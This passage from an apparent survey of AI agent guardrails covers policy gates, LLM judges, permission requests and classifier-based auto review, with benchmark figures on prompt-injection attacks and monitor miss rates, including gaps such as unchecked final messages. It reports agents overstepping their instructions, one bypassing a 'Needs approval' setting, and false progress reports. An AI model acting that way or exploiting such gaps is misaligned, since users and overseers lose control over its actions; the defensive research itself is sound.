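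Putting the rules in the prompt and enforcing them with a gate work well together. A model that has read the rules can follow them when planning, and the gate catches the cases where it doesn't. Palumbo and colleagues kept the written policy in the agents' prompts when they tested their gate on τ²-bench.

### Rules about one call

AgentSpec is a language for rules that a program checks while an agent runs. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, summarise its rules as a trigger, a condition and an enforcement mechanism. The refund rule has these three parts:

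```
trigger      the agent calls the refund tool
condition    the payment method differs from the one on the order
enforcement  stop the call
```

The trigger keeps the program from checking every rule at every step. When the agent calls the refund tool, the program evaluates the condition and stops the call if the condition is true. A company could choose a milder response, such as asking a member of staff.

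This form suits rules about a particular action and the records it touches. It is harder to write a rule such as "don't email anything confidential to outsiders if untrusted text may have influenced the message". An email tool's input contains an address and some text, but no record of where the text came from. Palumbo and colleagues say that AgentSpec can express conditions on the sequence of events in a run, but can't follow data from one event to the next or between agents.

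### Rules about where data came from

FORGE, the gate that Palumbo and colleagues built, keeps a graph of the run. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, with links to the earlier events that may have influenced it. The rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases. In simplified form, the rule against leaks is:

```
Deny(x)     :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
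Tainted(x)  :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)  :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and commas mean "and". The top line blocks an action if it sends something outside, untrusted input may have influenced it, and it may carry a secret. The other two lines define "tainted". Untrusted input is tainted, and so is anything that depends on something tainted, however many steps away. Two similar lines define "has secret".

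In the merger example, the agent reads the tainted outside document and then the secret file. The email depends on both, so FORGE blocks it. FORGE would allow an email that depended only on the outside document. The links also run between agents, so one agent can't remove the taint by passing the text to another.

This depends on recording every link. If a harness compacted the conversation and logged the summary as a new message with no link to the original messages, the taint would disappear. For model calls, FORGE instead marks too much as tainted, because it links each reply to every message in the model's input. After an agent has read one untrusted page, nearly everything it does may count as tainted, and a strict rule will then block a lot of legitimate work.

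Palumbo and colleagues measured this drawback with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain instructions from an attacker. In the four setups below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. That repetition alone had cut successful attacks from 25.2% to 14.1%.

| Added defence | Successful attacks (%) | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) |
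|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 83.7 | 72.5 |
| A model picks the allowed tools in advance | 3.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 |
| FORGE, strict rules on data flow | 0.6 | 33.2 | 34.4 |
| FORGE, rules on each action's origin | 0.9 | 62.5 | 63.8 |

FORGE's strict rules block any consequential action after the agent has read untrusted text. Its other policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where the recipient or target came from, which lets the agent complete almost twice as many ordinary tasks. Palumbo and colleagues emphasise that comparison, but the simple tool filter also performs well. It lets through about three times as many attacks as FORGE's second policy, but the agent completes 11 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks. A company with little to lose from an occasional attack might reasonably prefer the filter.

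The benchmark also counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempted the harmful call but FORGE blocked it. Without those, the attack success rate for FORGE's second policy falls to 0.2%. The remaining attacks affect only the agent's final message, which the gate didn't check.

Enforcement can also improve an agent's work. Palumbo and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on τ²-bench, running each task four times. With the gate, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, though Gemini's airline score fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The airline gain came almost entirely from tasks where the gate had blocked something, probably because blocking a mistaken action, such as a cancellation, gives the agent a chance to correct itself. The benchmark grades agents partly on following the same policy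 that the gate enforced, so a company whose rules protect it from rare disasters shouldn't expect more completed tasks.

Their test with several agents used MALADE, a system that looks for links between drugs and health problems in US drug-label data. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before querying the data, and approval for one session didn't carry over to another. Enforcing this rule cut unauthorised queries across 15 runs from 40 to zero. All 15 answers were correct with or without enforcement, but enforcement raised the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds because agents queried the data, were refused, asked for approval and tried again.

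### What LEANGUARD proves

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Sankar and colleagues wrote LEANGUARD's rules in it, along with a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean. They then proved that, for any policy written in their rule language and any history, the program allows a call only if it satisfies that definition. Lean checks the proof when a developer builds the policy, so the proof adds no delay during a run.

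The rules can refer to the past in three ways, shown here with refunds:

- *Once*: at some earlier point, the agent looked up this order.
- *Previous*: the last event concerning this order was a status check.
- *Since*: the customer has stayed logged in since confirming the refund.

Rules like these are easy to program slightly wrong, for example by accepting a lookup of a different order. The proof rules out errors in how the program evaluates a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule itself is right or that the database is correct.

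With LEANGUARD in place, no call that its policy forbids took effect on τ²-bench. The gate stopped 1,702 calls over 2,780 conversations, but not all of them would have done harm. In 534 of these calls, the agent had no permit for the tool, nearly always because a telecom agent had tried to operate the customer's own phone. Such attempts had no effect without the gate either.

About one in seven stops was unnecessary. Two rules that were stricter than the benchmark's written policy caused 164 of these stops. Another 72 came from faults in the software that connected the gate to the benchmark, such as mishandled price precision.

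The gate also affected how many tasks the agents completed. Sankar and colleagues compared no gate, a gate that only reported that the call hadn't run, and a gate that also gave the failed rule and a hint:

| Tasks completed (%) | No gate | Refusal only | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Airline | 68.8 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Telecom | 73.3 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| All | 72.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 |

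They report that the overall change with feedback is not statistically significant, but retail scores fell by nearly eight percentage points. When they ran one model four times on a smaller set of tasks, its retail score also fell, from 86.9% to 75.0%. One of the two overly strict rules, which limits each order to one modification, may explain some of the drop, since it applied to 158 retail calls.

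These figures look worse than FORGE's on the same benchmark, but the two gates can't be compared fairly because FORGE's test used much stronger models, which may recover better from a refusal.

### After a refusal

Agents often retry the same call after a bare refusal. With feedback, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Agents also met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the refused actions, compared with 5.5% without feedback. The share is low partly because many of the refused actions were never allowed.

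Sankar and colleagues also tried using Lean to correct refused calls. Lean searches a short list of edits for one that the policy allows, and returns it with a proof. Of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, it found an edit for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 of these, the edit redirected a refund to the original payment method, as the lamp refund needed. Such an edit obeys the policy, but the customer may not want it, so somebody has to decide in advance which edits preserve the customer's intention. Sankar and colleagues ran this search on recorded refusals, so no agent has yet received a correction during a conversation.

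They also tested the gate against attackers in seven kinds of simulated application, including telecom, medicine and finance. Attackers who instructed the agent directly succeeded 57.9% of the time without the gate and 5.9% with it. But this version of the gate gave agents no authority to change anything, so the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom results are more informative, because ordinary telecom tasks rarely require changes. Agents completed 75% of those tasks with or without the gate, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

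In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, the gate had allowed no change to any record. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. A gate on tool calls can't prevent that unless replies must also pass a check before the agent sends them.

### From a policy document to code

Writing these rules by hand takes time. LEANGUARD's policies for τ²-bench needed 45 rules in 583 lines of code to cover 43 tools, and people corrected a language model's draft to produce them. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) try to automate more of this work in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. They work for Sondera, which publishes the software that enforces the resulting rules.

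Their system takes an agent's prompt, the descriptions of its tools and the company's policy documents, and produces rules in Cedar, an open-source access-control language from Amazon Web Services. An ordinary program first turns the tool descriptions into a *schema*, a list of the actions and data that the rules may mention. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then drafts the rules, and they go through two kinds of check:

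- A program looks for incorrect syntax, references to things missing from the schema, rules that conflict and rules that can never have any effect.
- A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the rules with the original text and grades them against a list of criteria.

The drafting model receives the objections and tries again. The program's checks are reliable for what they cover, but only the second model checks whether a rule means the same as the sentence it came from.

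Translating a policy into code can add decisions that the policy doesn't contain. For example, the policy tells the agent to retrieve only the information it needs. In Cedar, this became a ban on requesting more than 50 records at once. Mondl and colleagues chose 50 because legitimate queries in the recorded runs were usually for ten records or fewer. The limit may be sensible, but a hospital that had approved the original sentence might still want to approve the number.

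Mondl and colleagues tested the system on MedAgentBench, in which agents work with simulated medical records. The safety policy came from an earlier project by Hong and colleagues, who wrote 88 rules in plain language and programmed 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues say that their system covers more of the policy, but they give no comparable count. Their published code cites 17 of the 56 bullet points in the policy document. Most of the rest concern what the agent writes, which Cedar can't evaluate. One omitted point prohibits the agent from claiming that it has finished something without verifying it, so this gate wouldn't stop false progress reports.

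Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs to see which ones the Cedar rules would have blocked. The rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record, depending on the setup. They present this as a strength, but most of those runs were ordinary medical tasks, and rules that refused every change would have blocked 100%. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing anything. In a replay, the agent can't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes or whether the agent could still do its job.

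Two of the published rules also combine to block even an ordinary request marked "routine". One forbids marking a request as urgent unless the user asked for urgency. The other, which Mondl and colleagues had a model copy from the earlier project's code, rejects any stated priority except the most urgent one. A check for contradictions might not catch this, because an agent can satisfy both rules by leaving the priority out.

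Cedar also doesn't store earlier events, so a separate program has to supply whether the user has confirmed a change or asked for urgency. That program detects urgency by searching the user's messages for words such as "rush" and "asap". Cedar always gives the same answer for the same facts, but those facts could be wrong if the program flags a phrase like "no rush" as urgent.

### Rules that need a judge

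Code cannot reliably check some rules, such as a ban on an agent sending personal data outside the company. A program can find phone numbers and names from the customer database, but it will probably miss "the woman on the third floor who is having chemotherapy", which could identify someone just as well. Recognising that as personal data requires a judge that reads the text.

Older judges learned a fixed list of forbidden content. Newer ones, such as DynaGuard, receive the company's rules along with the text to check, so the company can change a rule without retraining the judge. This only works if the judge applies the rules it receives. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this in two ways.

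Changing the order of the rules, which should make no difference, lowered the accuracy of DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter version from 81.65% to 74.23%. In a second test, only the rule that a text broke was removed from the list, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard changed its verdict in only 36% of these cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard seems to have judged the texts partly by general standards of what is unsafe rather than by the listed rules. That would be a problem for a company with unusual rules, such as one that lets its agent discuss medicines that most companies would avoid.

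Written reasoning helps but is slow. Qwen3-4B took about 8.4 seconds per verdict with it and a quarter of a second without. Li and colleagues built a judge, LPG, to keep the benefit without the delay. Before each verdict it performs ten steps of *latent reasoning*, in which the model feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of writing words. They trained four of the steps to capture the user's intention and six to capture the relevant rules. LPG then writes only the verdict and the number of any broken rule, so people can check which rule it chose but can't read the reasoning behind the choice.

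| Judge | Accuracy on GuardSet-X (%) | Accuracy on altered DynaBench (%) | Average time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6 | 63.1 | 238 |
| Qwen3-4B, written reasoning | 77.3 | 65.0 | 8,383 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 81.0 | 59.5 | 232 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7 | 71.8 | 1,296 |
| LPG-4B | 96.9 | 72.2 | 748 |

The altered DynaBench is the better test of whether LPG solved the problem, because it includes shuffled lists and missing rules. LPG beat DynaGuard-8B on it by only 0.4 percentage points, though with half the parameters and less delay, and more than a quarter of LPG's verdicts were still wrong. LPG's large lead was on GuardSet-X, but its training data included other examples from that dataset.

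Most of this research concerns conversations, but Li and colleagues ran one test on records of agents using websites. LPG scored 77.9 and DynaGuard-4B scored 77.0 on F1, a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms. GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024, scored 87.8. A company that can tolerate the extra delay and cost may do better with a strong general model than with a small specialised judge.

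### Judging the whole run

Individually harmless actions can add up to a violation. An agent that is allowed to refund up to $50 without approval could give one customer ten refunds of $49. A gate can enforce a limit on the total if somebody has written that rule. A judge that reads the whole run might detect the pattern without such a rule.

OpenAI's monitor for internal Astra runs, described earlier, is an example. Unlike a gate, it may raise the alarm only after some of the damage has happened.

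A judge can check rules that a gate doesn't cover. In the LEANGUARD tests, Qwen3.8-27B checked each τ²-bench conversation against the full written policy, including the parts not turned into code. It flagged 9.7% of conversations run without the gate and 6.5% of those run with the gate and feedback. Sankar and colleagues then examined the 88 flagged conversations in the second group.

Some of the flags exposed real gaps in the gate. Agents handed customers to a human too early or exceeded the limit on total mobile data added to an account, and the gate had no rules for either. In a few cases, the gate relied on an incorrect confirmation. A language model simulated the customer's confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded an approval that left out a condition such as a spending limit.

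In other cases the judge was wrong because it lacked information. It flagged 18 mobile roaming activations that the gate had allowed because the phone company's records showed the customer was abroad. A judge that sees only the conversation will keep making this mistake, so it should also receive the facts the gate used. That won't fix every error, since Advani's judges did poorly at spotting false claims of success even when they could read the tools' output.

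### What each design costs

The tests used different models and tasks, so the table can't rank the designs. It does show which costs researchers have measured.

| | FORGE | LEANGUARD | Cedar rules from Mondl and colleagues | LPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per check | Under 1 ms | Not reported | Not reported | 748 ms |
| Misses | 0.9% of attacks on AgentDojo | None under its own rules; a judge flagged 6.5% of conversations | Not measured | Included in the 15.5% of verdicts that were wrong |
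| False blocks | Not counted | At least 164 of 1,702 stops exceeded the written policy | Not measured | Also included in the 15.5% |
| Change in task success (percentage points) | +6.8 airline, +1.1 retail, −21.2 AgentDojo | −1.8 with feedback | Not measured | Not measured |
| Writing the rules | Datalog rules for each field, and links to every tool | 45 rules for 43 tools, corrected by hand | A model drafts them; a program supplies facts about the run | Plain language |

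Checking a rule in code takes almost no time compared with a call to a model. Most of the delay comes from what the agent does after a refusal. In the test with classified files, FORGE raised the average time per task from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1. He and Yu report a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds for their gate, which checks proposed changes to cloud servers against the actual state of the system. The gate also checks whether an action fits the agent's stated reason for it. In their own benchmark, that check caught the 7% of unsafe proposals that the ordinary rules had let through.

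The amount of work depends heavily on the tools. A refund tool has a few inputs with clear meanings, but a tool that runs any command on a computer can do almost anything. LEANGUARD blocks a call when it can't determine what the call would do. In the attack tests, it blocked 5,792 calls for this reason, and almost half of them were general commands like these. Coding agents depend on such commands and would be useless if they were all blocked, so a sandbox is often more practical for these agents than a rule about the command itself.

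### What agent products include

Coding products already include simple versions of these controls. Codex runs commands in a sandbox. Claude Code has lists of actions to allow, refuse or ask the user about. It also supports *hooks*, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points in the loop. A hook that runs before a tool call can block the call, so developers can use it as a gate. The Cedar rules from Mondl and colleagues attach to the same point.

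Both products also read project instructions from text files, called AGENTS.md in Codex and CLAUDE.md in Claude Code. The harness only adds this text to the model's input, so an instruction such as "Never push code without running the tests" is a prompted rule that the agent can ignore. A hook can enforce the same rule by stopping the push.

Developers can also add a stronger check from outside the agent. Palumbo and colleagues connected FORGE to the Copilot Chat agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and used it to block the agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents, includes a guide to writing policies in natural language for companies that would rather not write rules in code.

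Buyers have little information about how well such controls work. He and Yu cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products. Only four came with agent-specific safety evaluations, and 25 disclosed no internal safety results.

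## When does asking a person to approve an action work?

When neither a fixed rule nor a judge settles whether an agent may act, the harness can ask the user. Asking is one of several ways people oversee agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, and found four ways they oversee agents. Developers set limits before a run, plan the work with the agent, watch it run, and review the result. They aimed for efficient oversight more than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, because the code was hard to review.

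A permission request belongs to the third kind, except that the harness determines when it happens. The user doesn't have to watch constantly, but has to judge an action after being away from the work.

### What a request shows

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Codex works freely inside its sandbox and asks when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. The request usually identifies the action by a command or file name, and Salerno and colleagues found that many people look mainly at that command or name.

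Requests often leave out whether the action can be undone and how it fits the task. In the dinner example, a request might read "Cancel Friday's table for eight?" That describes the action accurately, and the user did ask to move the dinner, so even a careful reader would probably approve it without knowing that the new restaurant hasn't confirmed.

### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

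A user could avoid repeated requests by deciding once what the agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. The user's goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven were *overreach*, meaning the user hadn't asked for them.

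One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had already allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the user. The third group wrote a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Model reviews first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
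| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked (%) | 59.6 | 53.9 | 39.6 |
| Average time spent (seconds) | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests, but the time saved was within chance variation after counting the time spent writing the rules.

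Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to decide on 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions as they came up. They approved 67% of those, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action. Part of that difference could be selection, since people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no requests about it. But the 39.6% in the table includes everything the "never" rules blocked, so selection can't explain the weaker protection. People may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risky actions, but Yan's experiment wasn't designed to test this. Yan also recruited some participants later for the rules group alone, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

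Even when a classifier sends every overreach action to a person for approval, the person may still approve it. In the model-reviewed group, the model sent all seven overreach actions to users, who approved 46% of them.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Calling the airport to confirm the flight counted as overreach, but it does little harm, and at least 84% of each group approved it. In the group asked to approve each action, only 21% let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling. That group allowed 94% of the required actions and 40% of the overreach, so they clearly could tell the two apart, though imperfectly.

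### Checking during the task or at the end

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, study a different kind of confirmation, in which the user checks work the agent has already done. They treat the timing of these checks as a scheduling problem. Each check takes time, but a late check lets the agent build more steps on an error.

A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, and an error spoils every later step until somebody corrects it. If the user checks after *L* steps, the expected number of steps to redo is

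$$R(L) = L - \frac{p\,(1-p^{L})}{1-p}.$$

With *p* = 0.9, a single check after ten steps leaves about 4.1 steps to redo on average. Checking after five and again after ten leaves about 2.6 in total, ignoring errors made while redoing them. If each step takes 20 seconds, the extra check saves about 30 seconds of redoing, so it is worth making if it takes less time than that. With *p* = 0.99, it saves only about 5 seconds. Their full model also includes the time needed to find an error, and calculating backwards from the last step gives the set of checks with the lowest expected time.

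Forty-eight people tried the schedule with a simulated agent that edited images, filled shopping carts and played a cooking game. They took 229 seconds on average to complete a task, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when checking only at the end. Thirty-nine of them (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. These checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

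The experiment probably overstates the average saving. Six of each participant's seven runs contained an error. With the step accuracies that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and an extra check in those runs only adds time. The experiment also didn't test a simpler schedule, such as one check halfway, so it is stronger evidence for checking during the task than for this particular schedule.

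The model assumes that the agent can redo a bad step. That is true of changing a shopping cart, but not of sending an email or cancelling a restaurant reservation, so those actions need approval beforehand. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### Permissions in commercial agents

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from research papers, with five commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026.

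| Agent | How it handled permissions | What the user couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, chat | "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval" | Stop a model from sometimes approving actions under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Requests, for example for access to a folder | Revoke access to files within an existing session |
| ChatGPT, chat | A request for every action that needed permission | Give approval in advance |
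| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | Approve or refuse what it did there |
| Codex | Requests, or optional automatic review | Turn on automatic review for some tools and not others |

In the Claude chat app, the agent created an email draft without asking, even though the setting was "Needs approval". The tool call contained a hidden field, `approvalRequired: false`, and Claude's stated reason was that it had inferred permission from the prompt. A user who relied on that setting would have been wrong about what they controlled. Products change quickly, so these gaps may have been closed since.

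Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend either to ask for approval often or to review actions automatically in a way users can barely see or adjust. Many of the proposals reduce the user's effort, define rules formally, or enforce them without relying on a model's judgement, but none does all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, while most of the commercial agents allow this to some degree.

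### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97% and reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic interprets this as approval fatigue, in which people stop considering what they approve. An alternative explanation is that most requests are harmless and people are right to approve them.

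An approval rate can't distinguish the two. Let *b* be the share of requests that a user ought to refuse, *s* the share of those they do refuse, and *f* the share of acceptable requests they refuse by mistake. Then

$$\text{approval rate} = (1-b)(1-f) + b(1-s).$$

If 1% of requests are bad, a careful user who refuses 90% of the bad ones and 2% of the rest approves 97.1% of all requests. A user who refuses 3% at random, without reading anything, approves 97% but stops only 3% of the bad ones.

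Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they are willing to object when they pay attention. But a plan contains many decisions, and a user who objects to each of 16 independent decisions 3% of the time would also reject about 39% of plans. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for a revision, so the 39% figure is weak evidence that fatigue leads them to approve individual actions.

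Researchers could get better evidence by mixing in, at random points, requests that users clearly should refuse. If fatigue is the cause, people should catch most of these early and fewer later. Researchers could also show the same requests to rested reviewers, measure how long people spend reading, and record how often they regret an approval.

Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

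Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, although the people who reached 50 requests may also be the ones who click quickly. But fatigue can't explain why testers missed about 83% early on. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared much about a test environment that held none of their own work. Anthropic was also arguing for its new default, so an independent replication would help.

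The harmless-request explanation also has good support. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed approval, and a separate reviewing model approved 713. If that model was roughly right, a person who approved all 720 would have been right about 99% of the time.

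So most approvals are probably deserved, but people still miss most of the rare requests they ought to refuse. That rarity may be one reason Anthropic's testers did so much worse than Yan's participants. Seven of the 18 actions Yan's participants saw were overreach, which gave them a reason to stay alert, and the requests described consequences in plain language. Approval requests seem to work best when they are few, understandable and reasonably likely to deserve a refusal.

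### Classifiers in place of requests

If most requests are routine, a classifier can handle them and leave fewer for the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing them inside the project usually need no review. A classifier judges most other actions, such as shell commands, in two stages. The first is quick and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons in writing before deciding. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person.

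The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval, and removes the output because it may contain an attacker's instructions. But without them, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, it could have found the job in a query or made it up.

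In Anthropic's tests, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in 10,000 real tool calls. They missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated the user's request as permitting more than it clearly did. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed code change) doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

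Codex's automatic review covers only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues report that it caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The second figure measures agreement with users' approvals, not whether those approvals were right.

Independent figures are scarce. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test in which auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, partly because file edits skipped the classifier. This suggests that auto mode's accuracy depends heavily on how clear the user's instructions are, though the 81% rate doesn't describe ordinary use.

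### What helps a person judge a request

The requests that remain need to show an action's scope, reversibility and fit with the task, the factors people weighed in the study by Salerno and colleagues. In one incident that Anthropic recorded, an agent told to "clean up old branches" tried to delete shared copies on a server, when the user may have meant only local ones. In another, an agent told to "cancel my job" picked the job with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to somebody else. In both cases, the user would have learned more from a list of what the command would affect and who owned it than from the command alone.

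The evidence that displaying these facts improves decisions is weak, because none of the experiments varied them one at a time. When Yan's participants were asked to approve each action, they let the assistant "permanently delete" an old timesheet as often as they let it buy $12 of travel insurance (35% each). The warning that the deletion was permanent may have had little effect, or participants may have thought an old timesheet wasn't worth keeping.

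The facts should also come from tools and records where possible, rather than from the agent's own account. In an early study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent's activity list gave 4 July as the date the agent had selected, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

For the dinner, a better request would be: "Cancel Friday's table for eight? The restaurant may give it away immediately. The new restaurant has received your request but hasn't confirmed it." The user could then refuse until the new booking was confirmed.

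## What can a guardrail not guarantee?

Every guardrail described so far wrongly let something through, wrongly stopped something, or relied on someone having written the right rule. Better engineering can prevent some of these failures, but others would remain even in bug-free code because they result from the limited information available when the guardrail allows or blocks an action.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, separates the two using an imaginary assistant that sends emails and transfers money for a user. The assistant has three rules:

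- **Personal data:** never email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list.
- **Daily cap:** never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
- **Revocation:** after the user revokes access, send nothing.

A program can check the cap and the revocation rule exactly, provided it has a trustworthy clock and its own record of what the assistant has done. Checking the rule on personal data requires a judge to read the email. Ray's paper is a preprint under review, but most of its theorems adapt long-established results in computer science and statistics.

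### Rules whose breaches show in time

The cap and the revocation rule are both *safety properties*, which means that any breach shows at some finite point in a run and nothing the agent does later can repair it. Suppose the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent Anna $450 today. The gate blocks a further transfer of $100 because it would exceed the cap, but allows one of $50.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that a monitor which watches a program and stops it before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. One of the paper's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". Once the program reads a file, the monitor switches to the second state and stops any later attempt to send.

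*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) sets two conditions for enforcement, which help explain why other rules are out of reach. *Soundness* means that everything the monitor lets out obeys the rule, and *transparency* means that the monitor doesn't disturb runs that already obey it. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a gate can be sound by blocking everything or transparent by allowing everything.

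A gate can't be both sound and transparent when it enforces the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed". If it blocks a proposed payment, it can disturb a run in which the confirmation would have arrived, so it isn't transparent. If it allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, it isn't sound, because nobody can take the payment back. Waiting doesn't help, because the confirmation could still arrive after any delay, so there is no moment at which the rule has definitely been broken.

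A more powerful monitor can avoid this problem. Ligatti and colleagues describe *edit automata*, which can hold actions back, release them later or insert new ones. In their example, customers at a market must pay for the apples they take. If a customer takes apples before paying, the monitor holds that action back until the matching payment arrives, then releases both. If no payment arrives, it never releases the action. On runs of finite length, an edit automaton can enforce any rule that a program can check on a completed run, by holding all actions back until the run so far obeys the rule.

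Agents usually can't work this way, because they need the result of one action before they can choose the next. A gate that holds back a payment has no real receipt to return, because the shop won't confirm a payment it hasn't received. Ligatti and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend a stricter standard for interactive programs, in which permitted actions go through one at a time without delay. Under that standard, being able to hold back and insert actions doesn't let a monitor enforce any more rules, unless something else limits what the program can do. Ray similarly proves that letting a gate replace a forbidden action with a permitted one doesn't extend the set of rules it can enforce.

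Adding a deadline can turn some of these rules into safety properties. In Schneider's example, a rule that nobody should wait forever for a resource becomes a safety property once it specifies a maximum wait. Similarly, the rule "Every payment is confirmed within 24 hours" is broken at a specific moment, when a payment is still unconfirmed after 24 hours. But a gate on the agent's actions can't prevent that breach, because it results from time passing rather than from an action by the agent.

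Changing the order of events is often more useful. In the dinner example, no gate can guarantee that the user eventually gets a new table for every one the agent cancels, but a gate can let the agent cancel the old table only after the new restaurant has confirmed. This rule is stricter than the user needs, since it also delays cancellations that would have turned out fine.

Schneider concludes that a monitor can't exactly enforce a ban on information leaks, because it observes one run and can't compare it with the runs that didn't happen. Suppose an outsider emails to ask whether Friday is still convenient, and the assistant answers "no" because the user has a hospital appointment. The reply contains no medical data, but it reveals something because the assistant would have said "yes" without the appointment. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as barring an assistant that has read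 the calendar from writing to outsiders at all. FORGE's data-flow rules were similarly strict, and agents using them completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

### When a program can't check the rules in advance

Before installing a set of rules, a company may want to check whether they can ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is often a mistake. The system that turns policy documents into Cedar code checks for such rules, but Ray shows that this check isn't always possible for rules that involve counting.

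Once rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether each is zero, the question of whether the rules ever block an action becomes *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Two such counters and a list of instructions are enough to imitate any computer program, so someone could write rules that step through a program and block an action only if the program finishes. To tell whether those rules ever block anything, a checker would have to determine whether the program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which is undecidable.

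A gate can still enforce these rules, because at each step it only has to update the counters and check whether the next action is forbidden. But the company can't have a tool that always works out beforehand what the rules will do.

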